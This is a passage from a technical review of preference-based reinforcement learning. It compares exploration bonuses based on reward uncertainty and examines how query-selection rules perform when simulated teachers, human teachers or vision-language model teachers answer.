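The error measures how poorly a network trained on the earlier tasks reconstructs the new pair, so it is large for unfamiliar comparisons. If 80% of the vote favours clip A, the weight is 0.8 · 0.37, or about 0.29, when the error is typical, and about 0.11 when the error is twice as large. The system also starts with mostly familiar pairs and gradually adds less familiar ones. This reduces the influence of doubtful labels early in training, when SURF's reward model has the fewest answers to learn from.

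Across eight tasks, PrefO2O matched or beat an agent that learned from scripted answers about the new task. Its performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when it moved from one kind of robot arm to another. In the same experiments, Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method received 100 answers for each earlier task and another 100 for the new one. It did poorly, probably because it needs far more pre-training data.

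This doesn't mean that borrowed answers are as good as real ones, because PrefO2O also started with a reward model trained on the earlier tasks, while the agent with scripted answers started from scratch. The earlier tasks were also closely related to the new one. For walking, they were standing and running with the same robot. If someone wanted an unusual behaviour, such as limping, the borrowed answers would presumably favour a normal walk, and no one would be asked to correct them.

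### What newer systems do about stored rewards

Relabelling has changed little. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) still recomputes every stored reward after each reward model update. It uses a language model instead of a human teacher, and DQN, another off-policy algorithm, instead of soft actor-critic. It also fills the first buffer by training on an arbitrary stand-in reward rather than rewarding unfamiliar states. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) likewise keeps PEBBLE's off-policy learning, draws its queries from the replay buffer, and uses a language model as the teacher.

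Offline methods label recorded experience with rewards only once. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains its reward model on a fixed set of human answers, labels all the recorded steps, and then trains the policy. The reward model doesn't change after its training, so the rewards never go out of date, but later answers also can't correct a mistake in the rewards that the policy learns to exploit.

UBP2, a planning method from Nabail and colleagues, stores each step in the buffer without a reward and calculates the reward with the current model whenever it draws that step for training. This gives the same target as relabelling the whole buffer, but the amount of computation depends on how many steps the agent trains on rather than how many it has stored. This is convenient when the reward model changes often. The Q-function still needs further training after each change, because V in the target comes from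 earlier training.

UBP2 averaged a 76.1% success rate on Meta-World, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, two earlier methods that don't learn a model of the environment. Most of this gain must come from something other than how UBP2 handles rewards, because a version without its exploration bonuses and query rule averaged only 62.6%. Exploration bonuses can also go out of date if they depend on the reward model.

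The forward-backward method of Yang and colleagues comes closest to removing the delay in updating the Q-function. When new answers change the goal z, the pre-trained networks compute the new action values directly, without passing the change back one step at a time. But the method got its best results with fine-tuning, which brings back some of the training that this direct computation avoids.

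## What does exploration guided by reward uncertainty add?

Relabelling and pseudo-labels make better use of clips the agent has already recorded, and a selection rule can only choose queries from those same clips. If a robot arm has never touched a drawer handle, the agent has to behave differently before the teacher can be asked about pulling it.

PEBBLE's exploration phase does this before the first question. Once the teacher has answered some questions, disagreement among the agent's ensemble of reward models gives a rough idea of which behaviour the answers don't yet cover. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RUNE, a method that gives the agent a small bonus for going where its reward models disagree, so that the replay buffer fills with clips the teacher can usefully judge.

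### The disagreement bonus

RUNE keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase and off-policy learning, and changes the reward that the policy maximises. For each step,

total reward = mean(r₁, …, r_N) + β(t) · SD(r₁, …, r_N),

where r₁ to r_N are the scores from the N reward models (three in most of the experiments) and SD is their standard deviation. The weight β(t) shrinks as training goes on:

β(t) = β₀ · (1 − ρ)^t.

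Suppose the three models score a step 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3, or 0.245. With the starting weight of 0.05 that Liang and colleagues used, the bonus is 0.012 and the total reward is 0.512. A step that all three models score 0.5 gets no bonus, so its total reward is 0.5. The agent therefore gets slightly more reward for the step the models disagree on.

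Suppose the teacher then judges some clips of this behaviour. If the teacher likes it, the models' estimates might move to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and if not, to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. In both cases the standard deviation falls to 0.041 and the bonus to 0.002, so the agent will keep returning to the behaviour only if the mean is high.

The bonus has to stay up to date for this to work, so RUNE extends PEBBLE's relabelling to it. After each feedback session, RUNE recomputes the mean and standard deviation for every stored step. It stores them separately so that it can change the bonus's weight at every training step without rescoring the buffer.

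The weight halves every log 2 / ρ steps, using the natural logarithm. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates:

| Decay rate ρ | Steps until the weight halves | Weight after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 690 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 0.018 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 | 0.045 |

At the fastest decay rate, the bonus is nearly gone after 10,000 steps, so the method amounts to ordinary PEBBLE with a brief extra period of exploration. Only the slowest rate keeps a noticeable bonus for much of a long training run.

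Even at its largest, the bonus is small compared with the reward. The models' scores lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three scores can't exceed 0.94, and the bonus can't exceed 0.047. The same formula can be applied to whole behaviours, such as those in the earlier example, where walking was worth 6, hopping 10 or 0, and crawling 5 or 0. Hopping has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, while both are 2.5 for crawling. With a weight of 1, hopping scores 10 and crawling scores 5, so the robot tries hopping and ignores crawling, which is also the best choice based on the value of information. With a weight of 0.05, hopping scores only 5.25, less than walking's 6, so the robot carries on walking.

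RUNE's bonus can therefore decide between behaviours with similar predicted rewards, but it won't make an agent give up much predicted reward. It probably matters most early in training, when the models have few answers to learn from and no behaviour is clearly predicted to be best.

### Comparison with other exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses are common in ordinary reinforcement learning, so Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three established ones. They added each to PEBBLE in the same way, with a decaying weight.

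| Bonus | What the agent earns it for | Extra networks |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | being far from a random sample of 512 stored states | none |
| Dynamics disagreement | steps where five networks predict different next states | five |
| Prediction error | steps where one network predicts the next state badly | one |
| RUNE | steps that the reward models score differently | none |

All four bonuses helped PEBBLE learn with less training, and RUNE helped most on every manipulation task in the main comparison. RUNE also achieved a higher return than the others on the harder pick-and-place task.

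A plausible reason is that the other three bonuses don't depend on the teacher's answers. An arm that swings through empty air in a new way gets the state-entropy bonus no matter how often the teacher has rejected such clips. RUNE's bonus for swinging disappears once all the reward models predict the same low reward for it. But with very few answers the difference may be slight, because networks trained on the same small dataset tend to make different predictions about anything unlike it.

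The comparison is not entirely even, because Liang and colleagues tuned the decay rate for every method but gave all of them the same starting weight of 0.05. The bonuses are in different units. One is a distance between states and another is a standard deviation between reward scores, so a weight that suits one may be far too large or too small for another. RUNE worked well at this weight, but a state-entropy bonus with a better weight might have come closer to RUNE's performance.

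### Success rates with fewer questions

Liang and colleagues also tested RUNE on six Meta-World tasks, each with two query budgets. The table shows some of the final success rates, with the standard deviation across five runs.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
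| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Opening a door | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Closing a window | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

RUNE had a higher average success rate than PEBBLE in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other two, where PEBBLE already succeeded every time. The bonus also raised the success rate of Preference PPO, the on-policy method, at pressing a button, from 0.35 to 0.51 with 10,000 queries and from 0.46 to 0.64 with 20,000.

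On all six tasks, RUNE with the smaller budget did at least as well as PEBBLE with twice that budget. This is weak evidence that RUNE halves the number of answers needed, because PEBBLE itself often lost little when its budget was halved. PEBBLE swept the object into the hole 80% of the time with either budget, and its success rate at unlocking the door fell only from 66% to 64%.

In a separate test on a window-closing task, Liang and colleagues cut the queries in each session from 50 to 10. PEBBLE's final success rate fell sharply, while RUNE's remained much higher. This is better evidence of feedback efficiency, though it comes from one easy task.

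On the sweeping task with 10,000 queries, PEBBLE has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Those are exactly the figures that would result if four runs always succeeded and one always failed, so the improvement from 0.80 to 1.00 could come from one run out of five.

Tuning makes this more serious, because Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates and reported the best results. If the bonus had no effect and every run succeeded with a probability of 0.8, the best of three five-run averages would still average 0.94, and it would be a perfect 1.00 about 70% of the time. PEBBLE has no decay rate to tune, so its results don't benefit from this selection. The consistent direction of the results suggests that RUNE helps, but the size of the gain on any one task is very uncertain.

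### Does the bonus improve the reward model?

If RUNE sends the agent to places where answers are most informative, its reward model should also become more accurate. Liang and colleagues tested this with the EPIC distance, which measures how much two reward functions differ, ignoring differences that can't change the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by two. On the door-opening task, RUNE learned a reward closer to the real one than PEBBLE did, and learned it sooner.

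The RUNE paper measured the distance between the learned and true rewards on states and actions from a random policy, to cover a wide range of situations. A randomly moving arm probably spends little time pulling the door handle, so the distance mostly reflects how accurate the reward is elsewhere. The result is consistent with RUNE spreading its questions more widely, but it doesn't show that the reward is more accurate where a trained agent needs it. Agents learned about as fast with an ensemble of five or seven reward models as with three, so adding models did not obviously make the bonus more useful.

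### A case where the bonus did harm

How well a disagreement bonus works depends on how well the disagreement measures reward uncertainty. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar bonus on the Walker task and on a simulated drone learning to fly continuous vertical loops, using on-policy learning and 1,000 answers from a scripted teacher.

The method draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the reward models' scores, then adds its absolute value to the mean reward. The average bonus is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. For scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it is about 0.2, or 16 times RUNE's initial bonus, and no weight shrinks it over time. The reward models' loss also includes a term that pulls their average standard deviation towards 0.05 to stop them from becoming identical,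 so the bonus can't simply fade away as the answers accumulate.

Merk and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. The table gives the best average return over three runs.

| Version | Walker | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| with a loss that accounts for uncertainty | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| with the bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| with resetting as well | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |
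| PPO with the real reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |

The bonus raised the return by about 50 points on Walker but lowered it by 127 on the drone task. In their discussion, Merk and colleagues nevertheless list the bonus among the largest gains on both tasks. The return on the drone task recovered only with the last addition, resetting. Before each round of reward learning, the system finds the reward model that predicts the newest answers worst and restarts it from random weights.

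Resetting may help because it keeps the models different from one another and removes one that has become badly wrong. The drones often got stuck after half a flip, and a bonus based on poor uncertainty estimates could easily lead them into useless states. But Merk and colleagues don't report a version with resetting and no bonus, so resetting might have worked just as well alone. With three runs and such wide deviations, even the harm is uncertain. It seems clear, though, that the benefit on an easy walking task didn't carry over automatically to a task where exploration was the main difficulty.

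### Exploring places that the teacher seems to like

A disagreement bonus also rewards places that are uncertain and have nothing to do with the task. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, instead encourage a robot arm to visit places that feature heavily in the comparisons and that it has rarely visited. For a gripper at position p, they calculate

g(p) = f_P(p) / f_E(p).

Here f_P(p) is the density of positions in the comparison data, meant to show where preferred behaviour happens, and f_E(p) is the density of positions the agent has visited. Suppose f_P is 0.3 near a door lock and f_E is 0.1, so the ratio f_P/f_E is 3. In an empty corner, where f_P is 0.01 and f_E is 0.05, the ratio is 0.2. If the agent then spends more time at the lock and f_E there rises to 0.6, the ratio at the lock falls to 0.5. SENIOR rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the learned reward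 with a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays.

RUNE would reward a visit to the empty corner if its reward models made different predictions there. SENIOR rewards the visit very little, because few comparisons show that corner. On the door-locking task, Ni and colleagues mapped where the arm went during the first 200,000 steps. With SENIOR's bonus, the arm increasingly explored around the lock, while with RUNE's it did not favour that area. However, SENIOR's bonus does little to encourage the arm to look for good behaviour that no comparison has covered yet.

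SENIOR also has its own rule for choosing questions, which looks for pairs that should be easy to tell apart. It draws random pairs from the replay buffer and keeps the 30% with the most movement, measured by how widely the gripper's positions spread out. From these it picks the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. If v_A and v_B are arrows of length 1 along the main axis of movement in clips A and B, the similarity is

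d = v_A · v_B.

The value of d is 0 for perpendicular movements and is supposed to be 1 for movements along parallel axes. But v comes from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a line but not a direction along it. Moving left and moving right give the same line, and the software's conventions decide which way v points. Unless the code corrects for this, d may be −1 for two clips of the same movement, and the rule will treat them as very different.

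### How SENIOR and RUNE compare

Ni and colleagues tested both bonuses on six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 queries, far fewer than in most of RUNE's original experiments. They added each bonus to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net, a method that also adjusts the reward model based on how well the resulting Q-function matches the teacher's answers. The table gives average success rates after a million steps.

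| | With PEBBLE | With Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No added bonus | 53% | 54% |
| RUNE | 60% | 70% |
| SENIOR | 86% | 97% |

This is also an independent test of RUNE. RUNE improved success on all six tasks when added to Meta-Reward-Net. When added to PEBBLE, it improved success on three tasks, made no difference on one, and reduced it on two, including door locking, where success fell from 82% to 54%. The PEBBLE comparison isolates the effect of RUNE's bonus less well, because the version without the bonus chose its questions by entropy and the RUNE version chose them by ensemble disagreement. Overall, the results indicate that RUNE helps when answers are scarce, but unevenly.

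SENIOR's lead over RUNE is much larger, but it can't be credited to better exploration alone. Adding either SENIOR's selection rule or its exploration bonus to Meta-Reward-Net beat the original method on every task, and adding both learned most efficiently. The selection rule accounted for most of the gain on door locking, while the bonus performed well on pressing a handle.

Ni and colleagues estimate that SENIOR needs at most a quarter as many queries as the other methods. On door locking, it reached almost 100% success with 250 queries, while the others needed 1,000 or more. The estimate comes from two tasks, and SENIOR's decay rate was the best of three tried, as in the RUNE experiments. A scripted teacher was also a strange choice for testing a rule that selects easy comparisons, because every comparison is equally easy for a program. The rule must have helped for another reason, perhaps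 because clips with more movement contain more information about the task. Performance fell sharply when the teacher answered 10% of the queries wrongly.

Policies trained in simulation also worked on a physical arm. SENIOR's policy opened a box in 90% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE, though both had succeeded 90% of the time in simulation. The policies were not trained further on the arm, so the result shows how well they cope with imprecise real-world measurements. It doesn't show that a person could have trained them with as few answers.

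### Planning towards uncertainty

RUNE's agent learns about a state with uncertain reward by visiting it. The exploration bonus is stored in the replay buffer at that visit, and the Q-function then needs more training before the policy changes. UBP2, the planning method from Nabail and colleagues, can aim for states the agent has never reached because it learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate actions before taking them.

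At each step, the planner considers 512 possible sequences of actions, usually seven steps long, and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the 64 best, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats this six times. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, then plans again. The score of a plan with H steps is

score = Σ γ^t · (R + λ_r · U_r + λ_d · U_d) + γ^H · (Q + λ_q · U_q),

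where the sum runs over the imagined steps. R is the predicted reward of a step and Q the predicted value of everything after the plan ends. The three U terms measure uncertainty about the reward, about the dynamics (what the environment will do next) and about the value. The λ terms are their weights.

RUNE reduces the weight on its exploration bonus on a fixed schedule, while UBP2 adjusts the weights on its three bonuses as it learns. It raises a weight when the current policy's actions have become less uncertain than those of a slowly updated copy of the policy, and lowers it when they have become more uncertain. UBP2 uses the bonuses only to choose plans. It trains its value networks on the predicted reward alone, so an outdated bonus can't distort them. When the query budget runs out, UBP2 stops planning and switches to a policy it has been training in the meantime.

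The planner needs a lot of computation because it predicts about 21,500 steps for every real one (512 sequences of seven steps, over six rounds). This is worthwhile for a physical robot, but much less so in a fast simulation.

### Which kind of uncertainty helps?

UBP2's lead over RUNE on Meta-World was largest in the drawer-opening task, where UBP2's success rate averaged 78% over training, compared with 36% for RUNE. RUNE was slightly better at pressing the button on a coffee machine, with 90% to UBP2's 86%. UBP2 differs from RUNE in almost every component, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of reward uncertainty.

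Nabail and colleagues' tests with individual terms removed are more informative. Every version in the table uses UBP2's own rule for choosing questions.

| Uncertainty terms in the planner | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics and value | 76.1% |
| Dynamics and value | 75.5% |
| Reward and dynamics | 74.3% |
| Reward and value | 69.8% |
| Value only | 72.5% |
| Dynamics only | 70.8% |
| Reward only | 67.7% |

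Removing the reward term lowered performance by 0.6 points, while removing the dynamics term lowered it by 6.3. Reward uncertainty was also the least useful term when used alone. Without the reward term, success at opening a door rose from 71% to 85%, while success at opening a drawer fell from 78% to 68%. With results that vary this much and only five runs for the reduced versions, a difference of 0.6 points is no evidence that the reward term helps.

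Reward uncertainty also enters UBP2 by other routes. The value networks learn from predicted rewards, so disagreement about rewards can affect the value term, and the rule for choosing questions uses reward uncertainty directly. Still, the UBP2 experiments are the most detailed tests of the separate sources of uncertainty, and they suggest that an agent with a model of its environment gains more from exploring what its actions do than from a separate bonus for uncertain rewards. In RUNE's experiments, by contrast, the bonus for uncertain rewards beat one based on dynamics disagreement. The difference may come from UBP2's planner, which depends on accurate predictions of the environment in a way that PEBBLE does not.

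Nabail and colleagues also reversed the bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success rates fell on all four tasks they tested, for example from 78% to 31% on opening a drawer. They suspect that the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but are a poor guide to danger.

UBP2 has limits beyond the mixed evidence for its reward term. Nabail and colleagues chose the planning length separately for each task, and success on the sweeping task was 36% with seven-step plans but 15% with eleven-step plans. When they replaced joint positions with camera images, UBP2 did well on Walker, but on Cheetah it fell behind a method without an environment model. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks over more episodes of practice. The proof does not establish how many answers the agent needs, and it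 assumes better-behaved uncertainty estimates than neural network ensembles guarantee.

### Exploring while asking about current behaviour

These methods seek out places where the reward is uncertain, which seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that questions should stay close to what the policy currently does. Their method, QPA, got worse when some of its questions came from the whole replay buffer.

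In that test, only the questions changed. An exploration bonus also changes the agent's behaviour. If the bonus leads the arm to a drawer handle, pulling the handle becomes part of what the policy currently does, so a question about it is relevant by Hu and colleagues' standard. Their error bound includes only errors in places the policy visits, so an answer about the handle starts to matter once the arm is there.

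Hu and colleagues describe their method as compatible with RUNE and similar techniques. They combined recent queries with Meta-Reward-Net but did not test them with an exploration bonus.

RUNE removes only part of the mismatch between questions and behaviour. It still selects questions by disagreement from the replay buffer, so they can be about states the agent explored but no longer visits. An obvious combination would use RUNE's bonus to guide the agent and QPA's pool of recent trajectories to supply the questions. A direct test would need four agents, one for each pairing of bonus (with or without) and question source (recent or all stored experience).

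None of the experiments here does this. RUNE averaged 60% and QPA 53% in Ni and colleagues' comparison, but the two methods differ in more than exploration. Ni and colleagues also tested SENIOR's selection rule and exploration bonus separately and together, but that rule selects distinct movements rather than recent ones. Nabail and colleagues' tests also come close. Adding the planning bonuses raised average success by about 7 percentage points, and adding UBP2's query rule as well raised it by about 7 more. So exploration helped even with ordinary queries, and better queries helped an agent that was already exploring. The tests don't include a version with only the query rule, so it is unclear whether the rule would help as much without exploration.

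The rule in UBP2 searches the whole buffer, although Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor choice. It may work in UBP2 because a planner can quickly return to a promising region once an answer confirms that the region is good. A QPA agent that has left the region would take longer to return.

Exploration could also help QPA's agent escape the trap that Driss and colleagues found in their navigation task. But a disagreement bonus would do this only if the agent's reward models disagreed about the rest of the map, and the ensembles that Driss and colleagues examined had learned nearly identical rewards.

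## Do the savings hold when real people answer?

In most experiments on query selection and exploration, a program answered the questions and never made a mistake. This favors rules that select uncertain pairs, because many of those pairs are close in quality, and people find close pairs the hardest to judge.

### Why close pairs suit a perfect teacher

A reward model's prediction for a pair of clips may be uncertain because the model has been trained on too few answers, or because the two clips are almost equally good. If a robot walks in one clip and lies down in the other, a person can pick the better one at a glance. If both clips show the same walk at slightly different speeds, the person may have to guess, while a scripted teacher still picks the right clip every time.

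Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, a correct answer to a query comparing speeds such as 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the range. But the person can't see the difference between those two speeds.

The Bradley-Terry model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the reward model considers each clip equally likely to be the better one. A perfect teacher's answer is then always worth 1 bit, while a person's answer is worth less the closer the clips are:

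| Gap in total reward | Chance that the person picks the better clip | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |

At a gap of 0.1, it would take at least 500 independent human answers to match one answer from the script. Random choice probably loses less when a person replaces the script, because fewer of the pairs it selects are this close.

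### Simulated teachers with human flaws

B-Pref includes a more realistic simulated teacher, which answers in four steps. It discards the query if neither clip reaches a minimum total reward. It declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise it picks a clip at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, after multiplying each clip's score R by a constant β, and then reverses its choice with probability ε. At β = 0, the teacher tosses a coin, and as β grows it becomes certain to pick the clip with the higher total. R is a weighted sum of the real rewards in a clip of H steps,

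R = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t,

so a γ below 1 gives the end of the clip more weight. Lee and colleagues define six teachers. Five of them differ from the perfect one in a single setting.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | picks at random with β = 1, so it errs more on close pairs |
| Mistake | reverses 10% of its answers, however easy the pair |
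| Skip | discards pairs in which both clips score badly |
| Equal | declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | uses γ = 0.9, which puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 of 50 steps |

The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the agent improves, because each is a tenth of the average total reward the current policy earns per clip. If a walker averages a total reward of 500 over 1,000 steps, it averages 25 over a 50-step clip, and each threshold is 2.5.

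Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE outperformed Preference PPO in most cases, especially on Meta-World. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. When 10% of the answers are wrong, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, even if the system accounts for the error rate. PEBBLE doesn't account for it and fits the wrong answers as if they were right. Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels to 95% and 5%, much like the allowance for random answers in the 2017 system, but this helped only marginally.

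On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. This is probably because the Oracle labels one clip as better even when their total rewards are nearly equal, such as 12.1 and 12.0, and the cross-entropy loss then keeps pushing the clips' scores apart. A tie keeps the scores close together, which is more accurate.

In the comparison of selection rules, which also used Quadruped, disagreement and entropy sampling beat uniform sampling, but a rule that spread the queries over different-looking clips did not. With the Equal teacher and 2,000 queries, the two uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules but still produced higher returns. So these rules pick closer pairs. Such pairs can be worth asking about if the teacher reliably reports a tie, but a person who can't see a difference may guess instead.

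Quadruped was also a favourable choice of task, since uncertainty sampling had already beaten random choice there in the PEBBLE experiments but not on Walker or Cheetah. Of the six teachers, only the Stochastic one becomes steadily less reliable as the clips become more alike. Its reliability depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The same β can therefore produce an error-prone teacher on one task and a nearly perfect one on another.

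### Six people and a maze

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared selection rules using answers from real people. Its method, OPRL, learns offline and picks its pairs of clips from recorded behaviour. In the test task, an agent pushes a ball through a maze to a goal. Training on the real reward scored 134.6, compared with 34.5 when every reward was set to zero, so the learned reward matters here. On several recordings of a hopping robot, a constant reward worked as well as the real one, so those tasks are of little use for comparing ways to choose queries.

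Six participants each answered 100 randomly chosen queries. The ensemble couldn't retrain fast enough between questions, so the researchers applied the selection rules afterwards. Each rule picked 15 of a participant's 100 answered queries, and the system learned from those answers. The researchers also pooled all 600 answers and repeated the test.

| Answers from | Random choice | Ensemble disagreement |
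|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 118.60 | 114.98 |
| User 2 | 119.81 | 114.40 |
| User 3 | 118.68 | 114.39 |
| User 4 | 123.21 | 121.97 |
| User 5 | 116.29 | 118.87 |
| User 6 | 121.88 | 121.89 |
| All users, pooled | 122.5 | 122.6 |

Random choice did better for four users, disagreement did better for one, and they tied for the sixth. The paper reports averages of 119.75 for random choice and 117.25 for disagreement, but the six disagreement scores average 117.75. With that correction, random choice leads by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The main text calls disagreement the best-performing version of OPRL, but on the pooled answers it beats random choice by only 0.1 points.

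Shin and colleagues suggest that selection needs a larger pool, because 100 queries contain few that are especially informative. The result for the pool of 600 gives this explanation little support. The advantage was also doubtful with a scripted teacher on the same maze. On a scale where training on the real reward scores 100, selecting queries by disagreement averaged 86.4 over three runs and random choice averaged 71.6. With an average that gives extreme runs less weight, the scores were 91.4 and 90.6. Random choice scored higher when the policy was trained with another algorithm.

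With six people and one task, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from selection. It also couldn't measure any saving in human effort, because every participant answered all 100 questions.

### Asking questions that people can answer

Information gain already favours questions that a person can answer with confidence, but only if the system has a realistic model of how people respond. Bıyık and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model and extend it with an "About Equal" option:

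P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))],

P(about equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] · P(A) · P(B).

Here δ is the smallest difference the person can notice. With δ = 1, the person calls two equally good clips "about equal" 46% of the time. This falls to 10% when the clips' rewards differ by 3.

Each question can also have a cost, such as the time it takes to answer. The system subtracts this cost from the question's expected information gain and stops asking when no question has a gain greater than its cost. If every question costs 0.3 bits, the system should ask one expected to yield 0.35 bits but not one expected to yield 0.22. To use this rule, someone has to decide how many bits a few seconds of a person's time are worth.

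Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain on people, who were not given the "About Equal" option. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. In each experiment, participants each answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three experiments. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the rewards learned with information gain.

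This is good evidence that the choice of rule affects how hard the questions are for people. But the experiment with people compared information gain only with volume removal, which gives its highest score to two identical clips. It did not include random choice. With simulated people, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random choice. The rewards were also weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. Participants ranked these features before they began, which probably made their answers more consistent than usual.

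Newer methods learn from experience which pairs people can tell apart. *DAPPER* models this directly to avoid queries that would get no answer. SENIOR's rule for picking clips with distinct movements has a similar aim. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that represents each clip as a point. Training moves two clips apart if the teacher could choose between them and together if the teacher found them too similar. The system then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common. Among these, it chooses the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, since the models may already predict the answers to the easiest questions correctly.

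With a simulated teacher that skips similar pairs, CLARIFY averaged higher than OPRL on all nine tasks at the lower of two skip settings and on eight at the higher. On the dial-turning task, for instance, CLARIFY succeeded 78% of the time and OPRL 57%. Mu and colleagues report that CLARIFY also did better with human labellers, and that the segments it paired were easier to tell apart.

### Time, fatigue and disagreement with the formula

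The number of queries is a poor measure of effort if some questions take longer to answer than others. *Beyond Labels* (2026) measured answer times outside reinforcement learning, with 83 people who selected one item from a set and 63 who ranked a whole set. The average time increased with the size of the set, roughly linearly for selection. A system can use these times to choose the question that gives the most information per second instead of the most information overall.

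Answer times can also help a system learn people's preferences, because a quick choice usually indicates a stronger preference than a slow one. Even when a pair is close, the slowness of the answer may therefore be informative. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines people's choices with the time they took, using a model of decision-making from psychology. On image preference datasets, this worked significantly better than learning from the choices alone.

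People may also disagree with the reward formula even when a pair is easy to judge. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. They could see each clip's total reward, which was meant to guide them on ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that earns a high reward can still look clumsy. A scripted teacher with a 10% error rate doesn't reproduce this. Its errors are random, while the volunteers tended to disagree with the formula in the same direction.

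None of these 2025 and 2026 papers measures how answer time, errors or fatigue differ between selection rules for preference-based agents. A direct test would have each person answer questions chosen at random in one session and by uncertainty in another of equal length, then compare the resulting agents. If uncertain pairs took twice as long to judge as random ones, a rule that selected them would take a third more of the person's time even if it cut the number of queries by a third.

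### A vision-language model as the teacher

Another way to reduce human effort is to have a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, answer the questions. Given a description of the task and two pictures of a robot, the model can choose the picture that shows more progress. It can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, but like people, it has trouble with close pairs.

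*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on pairs of frames from the same demonstration. The prompt encouraged caution and let the models decline to answer.

| Distance between frames | No answer | Correct, when there was an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6 to 10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11 to 20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21 to 30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | almost 100% |

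The rows for larger distances cover fewer tasks, so they are not exactly comparable, but the trend is clear. SPEAR therefore scores each query by

score = P(the model gives an answer) · information gain.

A small network estimates the probability of an answer from how much the two images differ, both overall and in fine detail. It keeps learning from which queries the vision-language model answers and which it declines. A pair expected to yield 0.35 bits if answered, but with only a 20% chance of an answer, scores 0.07. A pair expected to yield 0.15 bits with a 90% chance scores 0.135, so SPEAR queries the second pair.

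Wu and colleagues compared SPEAR with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that shows a vision-language model randomly chosen pairs. SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach a 30% success rate at opening a drawer, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The model answered 676 of SPEAR's queries, only 7% fewer than the 729 it answered for RL-VLM-F. Nearly all the saving came from asking fewer questions that the model declined, rather than from learning more from each answer.

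A separate test on the same task compared four selection rules. To save computation, it replaced the vision-language models with a program designed to decline and make mistakes as often as they did.

| Selection rule | Final success |
|---|---|
| Random | 14% |
| Information gain only | 21% |
| Chance of an answer only | 70% |
| Both, as in SPEAR | 81% |

The standard deviations are 13 to 24 points, so the gap between the last two rules is uncertain. The large gap between choosing questions by information gain alone and by the chance of an answer alone is much more convincing. It suggests that when a teacher often declines to answer, avoiding unanswerable questions can matter more than asking the most informative ones.

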